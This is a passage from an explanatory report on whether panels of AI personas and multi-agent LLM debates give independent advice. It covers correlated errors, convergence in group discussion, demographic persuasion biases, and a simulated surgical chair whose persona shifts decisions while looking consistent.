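| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Personas with a correlation of r between them are equivalent to at most 1/r independent advisers, however many a user consults. At a correlation of 0.8, a thousand personas are equivalent to about 1.25 independent advisers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, took this formula from Leslie Kish's 1965 book on survey sampling and applied it to panels of language models. According to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the formula is exact for raw errors only if every adviser's errors vary by the same amount. The correlation also leaves out any error that is the same in every case. For example, five advisers who each rate every company 0.2 too high, apart from unrelated noise, have a correlation of 0 and count as five independent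 advisers, but their average is still 0.2 too high.

### Disagreement is not independence

Suppose a model without a persona rates a company's outlook 0.2 too high on a scale from −1 to +1. An optimist persona adds 0.3 to the rating and a pessimist persona subtracts 0.3, so the optimist's rating is 0.5 too high and the pessimist's is 0.1 too low. The two ratings differ by 0.6, but their average is still 0.2 too high.

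The gap between the two answers doesn't help the user find the error, because it would be 0.6 whether the model's own reading was much too high, much too low or exactly right. The pessimist is closer to the truth here, but the optimist would have been closer if the model had started 0.2 too low.

The same two personas might then assess two more companies:

| | Model's own error | Optimist's error | Pessimist's error | Error of their average |
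|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Company B | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Company C | +0.3 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.3 |

The personas never agree, but their errors rise and fall together perfectly. Their correlation is 1, so by the formula they are one adviser.

A well-known identity seems to contradict this. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use it to explain why mixed groups of forecasters do well:

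squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

For company A, this gives 0.13 − 0.09 = 0.04, which is 0.2². More disagreement between the personas would not make the result smaller here. If they push by 0.5 instead of 0.3, the calculation becomes 0.29 − 0.25, which is again 0.04, because the extra disagreement raises the personas' average squared error by exactly the amount it subtracts. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, cites critics who make the same objection in general terms, and therefore counts a crowd as diverse only if its members' errors are weakly correlated.

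Even a lower correlation between advisers' errors doesn't always make their average more accurate. Suppose the errors of five runs of one model have a variance of 10, with 8 shared by all the runs and 2 from noise. Their correlation is 0.8. If each run is then given a persona that misjudges different companies and adds 6 to the variance, the correlation drops to 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5, and the effective number of advisers rises from 1.2 to 1.7. But each adviser is now less accurate, and the variance of the average's error rises from 8 + 2/5 = 8.4 to 8 + 8/5 = 9.6.

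### How different are the personas?

Some personas give nearly identical answers. In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), one model forecast economic figures such as unemployment in a variety of economist personas. The middle half of the personas' forecasts typically spanned no more than a thousandth of a percentage point, compared with at least 0.17 points for human forecasters. The short seller and the long-only investor in Asaad and colleagues' study, whose prompts told them what to look for, differed much more.

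Longer descriptions don't necessarily solve the problem. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, had eight models answer a 44-question personality test as 1,144 invented people, each described by 26 attributes such as age, politics and hobbies. They compared the answers with those of 2,058 real people in the United States. By their estimate, the real answers varied in about 14 independent ways, while those from the general-purpose models varied in only five to seven, a shortfall they call persona collapse. Adding more personas, up to 1,100, barely narrowed the gap.

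Personas that have collapsed can still give very different answers. The models that followed the descriptions most faithfully also exaggerated them, so that personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations. Groups of real people usually differ by less than half a standard deviation. The exaggerated personas formed a few clusters of caricatures with little in between. One model built for role-play gave answers that varied in more ways than people's do, but they resembled the answers of only about 6% of the real participants. The study tested mostly small open models on a personality test and included no general-purpose GPT, Claude or Gemini model, so it is only indirect evidence about analyst personas reading a report.

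In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tried to make personas as different as possible and tested them on questions with known answers. They wrote 50 unusual personas, including a Zen master who speaks in koans. For each of 23 small open models, they used the model's internal representations to rank all teams of three by dissimilarity, from near-copies to the most dissimilar, and tested eleven teams along that range. The dissimilarity of the personas had no effect on how often the three agents disagreed in their first answers.

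The personas also made the models less accurate. After discussion, teams with nearly identical personas scored 4 to 7 percentage points below teams without personas on three of the question sets, and teams with the most dissimilar personas recovered only part of that loss. Stronger models tended to lose less accuracy, so a current commercial model might lose none.

An adversarial role can fail too. In *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026), six model families drafted constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. One model played all the characters in each of 40 sessions, half of which included an adversary called the Hegemon. The Hegemon voted against 94% of the provisions when Z-AI's model played it, but for every provision when the Mistral or Elephant Alpha model did. On those two models, its opening proposals were already indistinguishable from those of the cooperative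 characters, so pressure from the debate can't explain the failure. Someone who sets up a devil's advocate on such a model could mistake its approval for evidence that a deal has survived criticism.

The drafts also depended on which model played all the characters. Half of the clauses from Z-AI's model concerned freedom of thought and expression, compared with 12% of those from GPT-OSS, although both models had the same cast. A user who ran only one of these models would have seen several characters debating and might not have noticed the emphasis they shared.

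### How correlated are their errors?

Few studies directly measure the correlation of errors between personas. In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) had one model diagnose patients as a panel of medical specialists. Errors had a correlation of 0.69 between agents with the same persona and 0.65 between agents with different ones. By the formula, replacing five copies of one specialist with five different specialists raises the effective number of advisers from 1.33 to 1.39.

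Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, gave three roles on GPT-5.5 the same claim and evidence and asked whether the evidence supported the claim. The sceptic was prompted to look for contradictions and gaps, the advocate to accept reasonable paraphrase and inference, and the domain expert to check names, quantities and coverage. Despite these opposing instructions, the roles' errors were correlated, at 0.52 to 0.86 between pairs. Three advisers with correlations in that range are worth between 1.1 and 1.5 independent ones. The roles also read each other's arguments, which may have raised the correlation.

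Ji then tested whether better-written personas would solve the problem. Seven alternative sets of prompts produced one promising rewrite, of the sceptic persona. It brought a gain of 5 to 6 percentage points, but this might be chance, given how many versions Ji tried. The panel got the same 49 of 120 test questions wrong under every version.

### Would different models do better?

Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared three kinds of panel on five sets of mathematics and science questions. The last column of the table below gives the formula's results for the paper's average correlations.

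| Panel | Correlation of errors | What five advisers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| One model, sampled repeatedly | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| Different models from one family | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Models from different families | 0.47 | 1.7 |

The correlation between repeated samples from one model is close to the correlation between Coburn and colleagues' specialists. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but changing the model family seems to reduce the correlation between errors more than changing the persona does. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for judges of e-commerce data. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes, and changing the prompt added little compared with changing the model family. The panel was still more accurate than any single judge.

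Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent models with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

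Some of those errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent models. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated, and changing the prompt's wording made almost no difference. Kohli did not test personas.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors either. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60, and models from the same company were only slightly more alike than the rest. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a larger study, covered more than 350 models. According to Kohli's summary, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on some tests, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three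 wrong options. The study also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, so a user who builds a panel from the best available models may be choosing those that are most alike.

Kohli's panel was no better than its best member. On one set of questions it scored 72.0% against 71.8%, and on two others the best single model was clearly ahead. When Ferreira and colleagues had several different small models answer separately and vote, the vote often beat the best of those models, sometimes by more than 10 percentage points. Random variation in the answers may explain the difference. Kohli used settings that suppress the random choice of words, which left little variation for a vote to remove, while Ferreira and colleagues took nine randomly varying answers. Nine votes from a single model without any persona raised its average score from 80.4% to 84.8%. A panel of personas may get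 a similar benefit just from asking several times, and a user could easily credit the personas with it.

### Evidence from forecasting

Forecasts are a useful test because they can eventually be checked against what happened. Aitchison and colleagues took 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament, such as whether Discord would announce plans to sell shares by July. They collected forecasts from five models and scored every possible split of five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one model. The best split used two forecasts from a model trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

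Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the two made such similar forecasts that either could replace the other.

Aitchison and colleagues attribute this to how far Grok 4's forecasts lay from those of the other models. That distance measures spread, which would not by itself have improved the average, as the optimist and pessimist show. The drop in accuracy without Grok 4 is more convincing evidence because it depends on what actually happened, but the drop is small and they give no margin of error. They also picked the best team using the same questions on which they scored it, which favours that team.

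Douven's results are less encouraging. He asked 15 models for probabilities on 254 questions from a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. Many outcomes were already public when some of the models were trained, so the fairest test uses the 94 questions settled after all training had ended. Douven scored forecasts by their average squared error, so lower is better. The plain average of the 15 models' forecasts scored 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 a user would get by always answering 50%.

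A formula that had learned each model's weight from earlier questions scored 0.241. It tended to give more weight to models whose errors differed from the rest, and the weights had little to do with each model's own accuracy. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. With only 15 models, the link between weight and independence could be due to chance. The method also needs a record of past answers and outcomes, which a board deciding on a takeover is unlikely to have for its AI advisers.

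### Would different evidence do better?

Advisers can also make the same mistake because they have read the same thing. If a company's annual report leaves out a lawsuit, every persona that reads only the report will miss it, and so will every other model. In an invented example, an adviser's error has a variance of 10, of which 5 comes from the model's habits, 3 from gaps in the evidence and 2 from noise. The correlation between two advisers is then the share of the variance they have in common:

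| Five advisers with | Shared part | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model and evidence | 5 + 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| The same model, different evidence | 5 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Different models, the same evidence | 3 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Different models and evidence | 0 | 0 | 5 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that different models have unrelated tendencies and different documents have unrelated gaps. Two news articles based on the same press release are hardly independent sources. Personas that each pick their own passages from one report, as in Asaad and colleagues' study, also add no new evidence, because all the passages come from the same filing.

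Ji suggests that reliable gains may need different evidence or different models, but did not test either. In Douven's comparison with the prediction market, the models answered from memory, and their average squared error was about twice that of the market's price on the date each model's training data ended. The traders may have done better because each could bring their own information, or they may simply have been better forecasters. So the case for giving advisers different evidence is strong in principle, but these studies provide little direct support for it.

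### What a persona panel can add

The best argument for a persona panel is that it brings up more considerations. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, asked seven models 100 open-ended questions on subjects such as AI ethics and religion, with and without personas. Another model extracted the separate opinions from each answer, and a program measured how far apart they were in meaning. Personas increased this distance, and a single sentence such as "You are an elementary school teacher" produced most of the increase. Raising the randomness of the output or asking for diverse perspectives had almost no effect.

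Adding age, race and location to the job title did not reliably widen the range of opinions further, and on three models the range narrowed. Using more personas widened it more than using longer descriptions. When Yao divided 20 personas into four groups, between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were missing from another. Part of this difference is due to chance, since about 30% were also missing when Yao compared two random halves of the answers from a model without a persona.

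Interviewing each persona over three rounds brought up largely different opinions from putting five of them in a group discussion, although personas added far fewer new kinds of opinion when they could read each other's answers.

Coburn and colleagues found a similar benefit in medicine, where the considerations can be checked. For each of 570 short case descriptions, a model created five relevant specialist personas, which listed possible diagnoses, challenged each other's lists and voted. On every model except the smallest, the final list contained 4 to 12 percentage points more of the diagnoses that doctors had named than a single agent's list did. Asking one agent 35 times did not produce the same gain on the one model where they tried it. Such a list could help a doctor who might otherwise overlook a rare disease.

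Neither study shows that a panel reaches better conclusions. Yao measured the range of opinions, not their accuracy, and an absurd opinion widens the range as much as a sensible one. Coburn and colleagues scored each list by the correct diagnoses it included, which tends to favour longer lists, and the doctor still has to decide which diagnosis is right. Their specialists also discussed the cases, so the gain did not come from separate answers alone.

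The number of personas that mention a risk is a poor guide to how serious it is. If credit analyst, risk manager and short seller personas on one model all warn about the same loan, the user has something closer to one warning than three, and can check it by reading the loan agreement. If none of them mentions the loan, the user doesn't have three independent assurances that it is safe.

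## How does a skew become fixed when personas discuss and one decides?

A skew can become entrenched in a group of personas in two ways. When the personas discuss a question, their views tend to converge, often with all of them on one side. If one persona chairs the group, its assigned role can push nearly every decision in the same direction. Either way, the group's output becomes more consistent, which a user can easily mistake for reliability.

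Both arrangements are common in research. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 papers in which AI agents debate a question, covering 151 systems. Distinct personas appeared in 54% of the systems, and 82% ran every agent in a debate on the same model. In 72%, every agent could read every other agent's messages, and in 38% a single judge made the final decision. Few of the papers varied only the personas, so it's hard to tell from most of them what the personas contributed.

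### The same agents, together and alone

Agents in a group may converge because they influence each other, or because each would have drifted the same way alone. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* by running the same agents both in a group and alone.

The researchers gave 25 agents everyday roles such as nurse, accountant and retiree, and had them discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration or whether politics should move to the left. All the agents in a discussion ran on the same small model, one of three with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Twelve agents started on each side of the question and one in the middle. In each of ten rounds, every agent read its own previous reply and those of other agents, then wrote a few sentences. In a third of the groups, each agent read replies from all 24 others, and in the rest from about six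 or seven. A separate model scored every reply from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for).

In the solo version, the agents started from exactly the same first replies, but from then on each one saw only its own previous reply. If the group loses more variety than the solo agents, the extra loss comes from reading other agents' arguments, apart from chance. Fadel and colleagues measured variety as the variance of the 25 scores:

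| | Variance, round 1 | Variance, round 10 | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alone | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% |
| Group, small-world network (about 6 neighbours) | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% |
| Group, two loosely linked blocks (6 to 7 neighbours) | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% |
| Group, everyone reads everyone | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% |

In 98 of 108 runs, the group ended less varied than the same agents working alone. But the agents also lost 44% of their variance when working alone. On average, this accounts for slightly more than half of the groups' loss, so discussion does not account for all of it.

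Nearly all of the solo loss came between the first and second rounds. Only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned position, so part of the loss may have occurred because later prompts left that instruction out. The agents may also have drifted towards the model's own opinion, which the study did not measure.

In 53 of the 108 runs, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side, and in 21 of those all 25 agents finished at the same extreme. If the 12 agents on each side had compromised by gradually averaging their views, they would have ended near the middle. The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in the groups, while it fell to 0.60 among the solo agents.

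By the tenth round of a discussion among 25 agents, the text also showed almost no sign of their assigned roles, such as nurse or accountant. A program correctly predicted an agent's role from its last reply 18% of the time, compared with 16% by chance.

The scoring model gave the same label as a human annotator to only 62% of the texts, though it came within one step on the seven-point scale for 93%. However, the result was again 98 of 108 when Fadel and colleagues instead used the positions the agents themselves declared.

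### How a slight leaning becomes unanimous

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains this kind of convergence with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Each agent chooses between two options, which count as +1 and −1. In every round it responds to the others' choices and to its own slight preference:

next average choice = tanh((J × current average choice + h) ÷ T)

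J is the strength of conformity, h is the shared preference and T is the amount of randomness in the agents' answers. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and +1. If J is greater than T, even a very small preference can move the whole group to one side.

For example, let J be 1 and h only 0.05, and start with an evenly divided group. The share of agents choosing the slightly preferred option then develops as follows:

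| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low randomness (T = 0.5) | 50% | 55% | 65% | 80% | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| High randomness (T = 2) | 50% | 51% | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% |

The preference is the same in both rows. With low randomness, each round's small majority adds to the pressure in the next, but with high randomness the agents stray from the majority too often for the pressure to build up.

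Okawa found the same pattern in groups of identical agents without personas. Ten agents on GPT-4.1 Nano built share portfolios, and six agents on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two AI answers was better. When the randomness setting was low, a modest initial preference for US shares, or for answers from the agents' own model, became the group's consensus within one or two rounds, and the groups performed worse. At higher settings the groups resisted this shift better, and mixing different kinds of agents made it more gradual.

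Turning the randomness down makes a single model's answers more reproducible, but this result implies that in a discussion it can also make the agents more likely to lock in an early leaning. A persona could add to this risk by strengthening that leaning or by making the agent more willing to conform.

Some models sometimes move away from a peer's view instead of conforming to it. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after reading another agent's view. If an agent at 60% confidence reads the view of a peer at 40% and moves to 70%, averaging the two opinions cannot explain the change. Dhayalkar found such moves, along with a general drift in confidence that depended on the model and on the wording of the messages.

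Small shifts in confidence add up if they keep going in the same direction. If every exchange raises a group's average confidence by 2 percentage points, a group that starts at 30% will reach certainty after 35 exchanges, and one that starts at 10% will take only ten more. In Dhayalkar's simulations, groups based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims regardless of how the agents were connected.

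Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. Dhayalkar's largest model has 9 billion parameters, and the strongest in Okawa's experiments is GPT-4, released in 2023. Newer models may hold their positions better. Fadel and colleagues warn against assuming so, because more accurate models tend to make more similar errors, but that finding concerns models that answer separately.

The discussion topics also matter, because an agent arguing about abortion has no document to check. Fadel and colleagues' prompt told agents to rely only on their initial belief and what others had said, which would make anyone easier to sway. But 13 of the 25 agents also had an instruction to favour information that supports their beliefs, and the agents still converged. Personas that discuss an annual report might keep returning to the figures, or they might settle on one reading of them just as quickly.

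### Whose answer prevails

The persona attached to an argument can also affect whether other agents accept it. Li, Liu and Feng (2025), in *From Single to Societal*, tested this on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all much larger than the models in Fadel and colleagues' study. For each of 455 difficult science questions, they prepared one right and one wrong opening answer and gave them to two agents with different demographic personas. Then they swapped the personas and kept the answers the same.

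After five rounds, groups were on average about 8% more likely to adopt the woman's answer than the man's. On GPT-4o, final answers were 10% more accurate when Black personas started with the right answer and White personas with the wrong one than when the starting answers were swapped. The opening arguments were identical in both cases.

Li and colleagues also paired an agent that had a persona with one that had none. Of the four racial personas, the White one was the least likely to persuade the other agent, on all three models and in both science questions and opinion debates. In 11 of 12 comparisons, agents were more likely to agree with an agent that shared their persona. The largest difference was on Gemini, where agents with racial personas changed their opinion 46% of the time when the persuader had the same persona, compared with 34% on average across all pairs.

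The researchers argue that competence cannot explain these effects, because accuracy varied little between personas when each answered alone. This argument is convincing for Gemini, but on the other two models, accuracy varied more between personas than trust did in three of the four comparisons on the science questions. The prompt also told agents to match their persona's abilities, as in Gupta and colleagues' early study, and this instruction may have contributed to the effects.

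Li and colleagues did not test professional roles. A chief risk officer persona would probably carry more weight than an intern persona making the same argument, but none of these studies tested this. Hiding the labels would remove their influence but would not stop the convergence, since Fadel and colleagues' agents converged even though they knew each other only by number.

Influence can depend on something even less relevant, such as who speaks first. In Ricaud and Galushko's constitution-drafting sessions, a Digital Rights Expert contributed an unusually large share of the final text. The software had sorted the personas by file name, so the Digital Rights Expert spoke first in all 40 sessions. Speaking order made no difference among the other personas.

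### Can better prompts keep the views apart?

Fadel and colleagues tried three changes to the prompts and the discussion procedure, each in another 108 runs.

In the first remedy, Private Anchor, each agent wrote a private reply as well as a public one, and was told to rely mainly on its own view in public. Role-Grounding Reasoning required agents to begin with an observation from their own role's daily concerns and barred them from using agreement as a reason. The most elaborate remedy, Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate, removed names, merged near-duplicate arguments and brought back earlier arguments from a side that had almost disappeared. Each agent answered twice, with the order of the two sides reversed the second time, and changed its position only if both answers moved the same way. Agents that had stopped changing position also had to respond to a devil's advocate.

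| | No remedy | Private Anchor | Role-Grounding | Order-Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at round 10 | 0.113 | 0.179 | 0.187 | 0.226 |
| Average round by which variance had halved | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Runs classed as full agreement or one-sided | 53 | 46 | 47 | 5 |

All three remedies preserved some variety, but mostly they delayed the loss by about one round. Even with a remedy, most runs lost half their variance, and the averages in the second row leave out the runs that didn't. None brought the groups back to the solo agents' 0.324.

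Private Anchor slowed convergence only in what the agents wrote in public. Their private replies, which no other agent could read, lost half their variance as early as in the groups without a remedy. A user reading the public discussion would have seen more disagreement than the agents' private replies contained.

Role-Grounding's success was equally superficial, since agents could sound like their roles and still agree with one another. The program guessed an agent's role from its final reply 74% of the time, up from 18%, but how much easier roles became to recognise in a run was only weakly correlated with how much variety the run kept (0.15). Stifini and colleagues similarly found that specialist roles changed GPT-5's vocabulary more than its treatment recommendations.

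The order-balanced debate was much better at preventing one-sided groups. Part of that success follows from its design, which blocks any change of mind that depends on the order of the arguments. The scoring model also helped run the debate, so it was not an independent judge of the result. Fadel and colleagues did not measure argument quality, so the procedure may have made agents resist good arguments as well as social pressure.

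Another remedy is to add an agent whose job is to object. In *Silence is Not Consensus*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) added one to panels of AI doctors answering hard exam questions. They found that the agents in two existing panel systems settled on an answer without real discussion in 61% to 89% of cases. Their "Catfish Agent" looks for weak justifications and overlooked diagnoses, and objects more forcefully the more readily the others agree.

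With GPT-4o, adding this agent raised accuracy on one set of questions from 36% to 50%. Among questions of intermediate difficulty, the share with no real discussion fell from 62% to 17%. The dissenter's position and tone seemed to matter as well:

| Dissenting agent | Accuracy | No real discussion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 62% |
| Advises the moderator only | 39% | 52% |
| Joins the team only | 44% | 33% |
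| Both, with a constant tone | 45% | 23% |
| Both, with an adjusted tone | 50% | 17% |

The whole-number percentages suggest that there were about 100 questions. If so, the differences between neighbouring rows could easily be chance, and even the overall gain is barely large enough to be convincing. Wang and colleagues also did not compare the dissenter with an extra agent that prolonged the discussion without objecting. AFlow, a rival method without an appointed dissenter, reached 48% on the same questions with the same model. The benefit may therefore come partly from making the model work longer.

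A persona assigned to dissent may also fail to do so. In Ricaud and Galushko's sessions, the adversary kept objecting on only some models, and even there the researchers found no effect on how novel the final constitution was.

### Seven agents and one chair

In many panels the members' views matter only as far as the chair accepts them. Bai and colleagues tested what happens when the chair has a persona but the evidence stays the same. Their main model was DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which they ran in October 2026, so this experiment avoids the problem of small or outdated models.

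The simulated spine surgery department had seven agents: a resident, a radiologist, a neurologist, an anaesthesiologist, a rehabilitation physician, a deputy and the chair. They discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which worn discs and bones in the neck press on the spinal cord. For each case, all the agents except the deputy and the chair gave their reports and risk assessments once, and the software replayed those words in every run. The deputy and the rehabilitation physician then argued about the options, and the chair decided.

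Only the prompts of the chair and the deputy changed. The neutral chair could run the meeting as it saw fit. The consultative chair had to ask junior colleagues for their opinions, respond to objections and include a fallback in its plan. The autocratic one had to decide quickly, brush objections aside and keep its plan short. The avoidant one had to magnify risks, look for further evidence and pass responsibility to the family where it could. Each version ran three times on every case, with these results:

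| | No persona | Consultative | Autocratic | Avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate now | 57% | 52% | 93% | 2% |
| Do more tests first | 42% | 48% | 7% | 95% |
| Surgery planned, now or later | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The autocratic persona raised the rate of immediate surgery in 13 of the 20 cases and lowered it in none. The avoidant persona lowered it in 17 and raised it in none. The consultative persona made no clear difference.

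The personas mostly changed the timing of surgery. Nearly every decision still led to surgery, and even the avoidant chair chose treatment without surgery in only 3% of runs, despite a prompt to prefer that option. Instead, it ordered about five tests per run, compared with 2.8 for the neutral chair and 0.7 for the autocratic one. But its medical judgement also shifted, as it considered surgery justified in 53% of runs, compared with 93% without a persona.

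Delay isn't necessarily a mistake. The study records what one team of surgeons did but has no reference answer for any patient, and guidelines accept both surgery and supervised rehabilitation for mild cases. Still, the avoidant chair never ordered an immediate operation for the six patients whom Bai and colleagues had classed as clearly needing surgery, while the neutral chair did so in 67% of its runs on those patients. For the six borderline patients, the autocratic chair ordered an immediate operation in every run, and the neutral chair did so in 56%.

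The effects held in two checks on ten of the cases. With GPT-5.6 Terra as chair and deputy, the chair operated immediately in 80% of autocratic runs, 50% of neutral runs and none of the avoidant runs. With the original model and reworded rules, the rates were 100%, 50% and 0%. On those cases, changing the model changed each chair persona's rate by 3 to 20 percentage points, much less than changing the persona from avoidant to autocratic did.

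The study changed the deputy's instructions along with the chair's, so the effects cannot be attributed to the chair alone. Under the autocratic chair, the deputy was instructed to offer only one option and to soften its disagreement, and its objections fell from 3.4 to 1.0 per run. Some of the chair's confidence may therefore come from hearing less opposition.

### Rules of conduct and personality traits

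The chair may simply have been following its prompt. One of the autocratic rules included a sample reply to an objection, that conservative treatment "would only waste time", which comes close to recommending surgery. One of the avoidant rules included a suggestion to order another MRI scan. These prompts fit the explanation that a persona works as an implied instruction.

Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second version that described only personality. The autocratic chair based its self-esteem on being right and tended to stop weighing evidence once it had formed a view. The avoidant chair was anxious and thought first about who would get the blame. Neither description mentioned surgery, tests, the family or how to run the meeting.

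With traits alone, the autocratic chair chose to operate immediately in 77.5% of runs and the avoidant chair in 15%, compared with 57% for the neutral chair. Relative to that baseline, the traits kept 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant one. A persona can thus shift a decision substantially even when its description doesn't mention the decision.

Other behaviour appeared only when the rules described it or something close to it:

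| | No persona | Rules | Traits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic: warning signs ignored | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| Autocratic: plan includes a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant: family drawn into the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

Traits changed how soon a chair decided and how many tests it ordered, but they did not make it abandon good practice. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training may suppress such behaviour. Another possible explanation is that models are better at carrying out a named action than at working out what an overbearing surgeon would do. However, the autocratic description included a tendency to stop weighing evidence, and that chair still ignored no more warning signs than the neutral one.

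A persona can therefore look harmless in a transcript. A chair may list the warning signs, include a fallback plan and take responsibility, but still choose to operate immediately in three-quarters of cases because of a few sentences about its self-esteem.

### Why the runs agreed more

Without a persona, the department reached the same decision in all three runs for only half of the patients. That rose to 85% with the autocratic chair and 90% with the avoidant one. Bai and colleagues point out that some clinical AI systems treat agreement between repeated runs as a sign of reliability, and by that standard both personas made the department much more reliable.

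But a chair that nearly always gives the same answer will agree with itself whatever the patient's condition. Treat each decision as a yes or no to operating now, and suppose the chair says yes at random with probability p. Then:

chance that three runs agree = p³ + (1 − p)³

At the neutral chair's 57%, this is 0.19 + 0.08, or about 26%. At the autocratic chair's 93%, it is about 80%, nearly all of it from three yeses in a row. The autocratic chair's 85% is therefore not very impressive, because random answers with the same share of yeses would reach 80% without using the medical records. The neutral chair's 50% is nearly twice what chance would give.

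Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for this effect. It compares pairs of runs on the same case:

kappa = (share of pairs that agree − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With the neutral chair, 65% of pairs agreed and 49.5% would have agreed by chance, so kappa is 0.155 ÷ 0.505, or 0.31. With the autocratic chair, 90% of pairs agreed, but 87.6% would have agreed by chance, so kappa is only 0.20. The chance figures in the next table differ slightly because they count each possible decision separately, not just yes or no.

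| | No persona | Consultative | Autocratic | Avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three runs agree | 50% | 40% | 85% | 90% |
| Expected by chance | 25% | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

These kappas are very uncertain because they are based on only 20 cases. The 95% interval is 0.02 to 0.58 for the neutral chair and −0.07 to 0.48 for the autocratic chair, so it is unclear whether kappa fell. There is no sign that it rose, even though raw agreement increased by 35 percentage points.

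The personas' decisions still depended partly on the patient. The autocratic chair wavered on only three cases, the same three in which the neutral chair never chose to operate immediately. It seems to have kept some of the neutral chair's ordering of the patients but lowered the threshold for surgery so far that almost all of them met it. Similarly, the short seller analyzing company filings could mark down every company and still rank them sensibly.

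An invented example shows how consistency and accuracy can part ways. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients should have surgery now and 40 should have more tests first. One chair gets each patient right 75% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, and another always operates:

| | Errors in one run | Three runs agree | Errors by majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy chair | 25 | 44% | 16 |
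| Chair that always operates | 40 | 100% | 40 |

The second chair looks perfectly reliable but is wrong more often, and a majority vote improves only the first chair's results. Agreement between runs can still be useful when the answers vary from case to case. Bai and colleagues mention a diagnostic system in which such agreement was the best available sign of a correct diagnosis.

One of their own cases shows that a user can miss other options when the decisions stop varying between runs. A 75-year-old man's walking had been getting worse for two years. Scans showed pressure on the spinal cord in his neck, but also signs of excess fluid in the brain, which can cause the same symptoms. The neutral chair reached three different decisions in three runs: surgery, treatment without surgery, and more tests. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time, and none of its three decisions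 mentioned the fluid.

The man's real doctors also performed that operation first. His walking kept getting worse over the following year, and they then put in a shunt to drain the fluid. A user who saw the neutral chair's three answers would at least have had a warning that the case was difficult.

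## How do people's decisions change when they consult AI personas?

A persona's skew causes harm only when someone acts on it. A director who asks an AI to argue against a deal might take the objections seriously, or might become more confident in the deal. Psychologists have observed both reactions to human devil's advocates.

### Appointed and real dissenters

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth describes two such experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four discussed how much compensation an injured person should get for pain and suffering. They sat at one table behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the researchers could script every message a participant saw. The participants all favoured a low sum, below $150,000. For some, the other three members appeared to agree. For others, one member sincerely argued for a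 high sum. In the remaining groups, that member made identical arguments, but only because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held.

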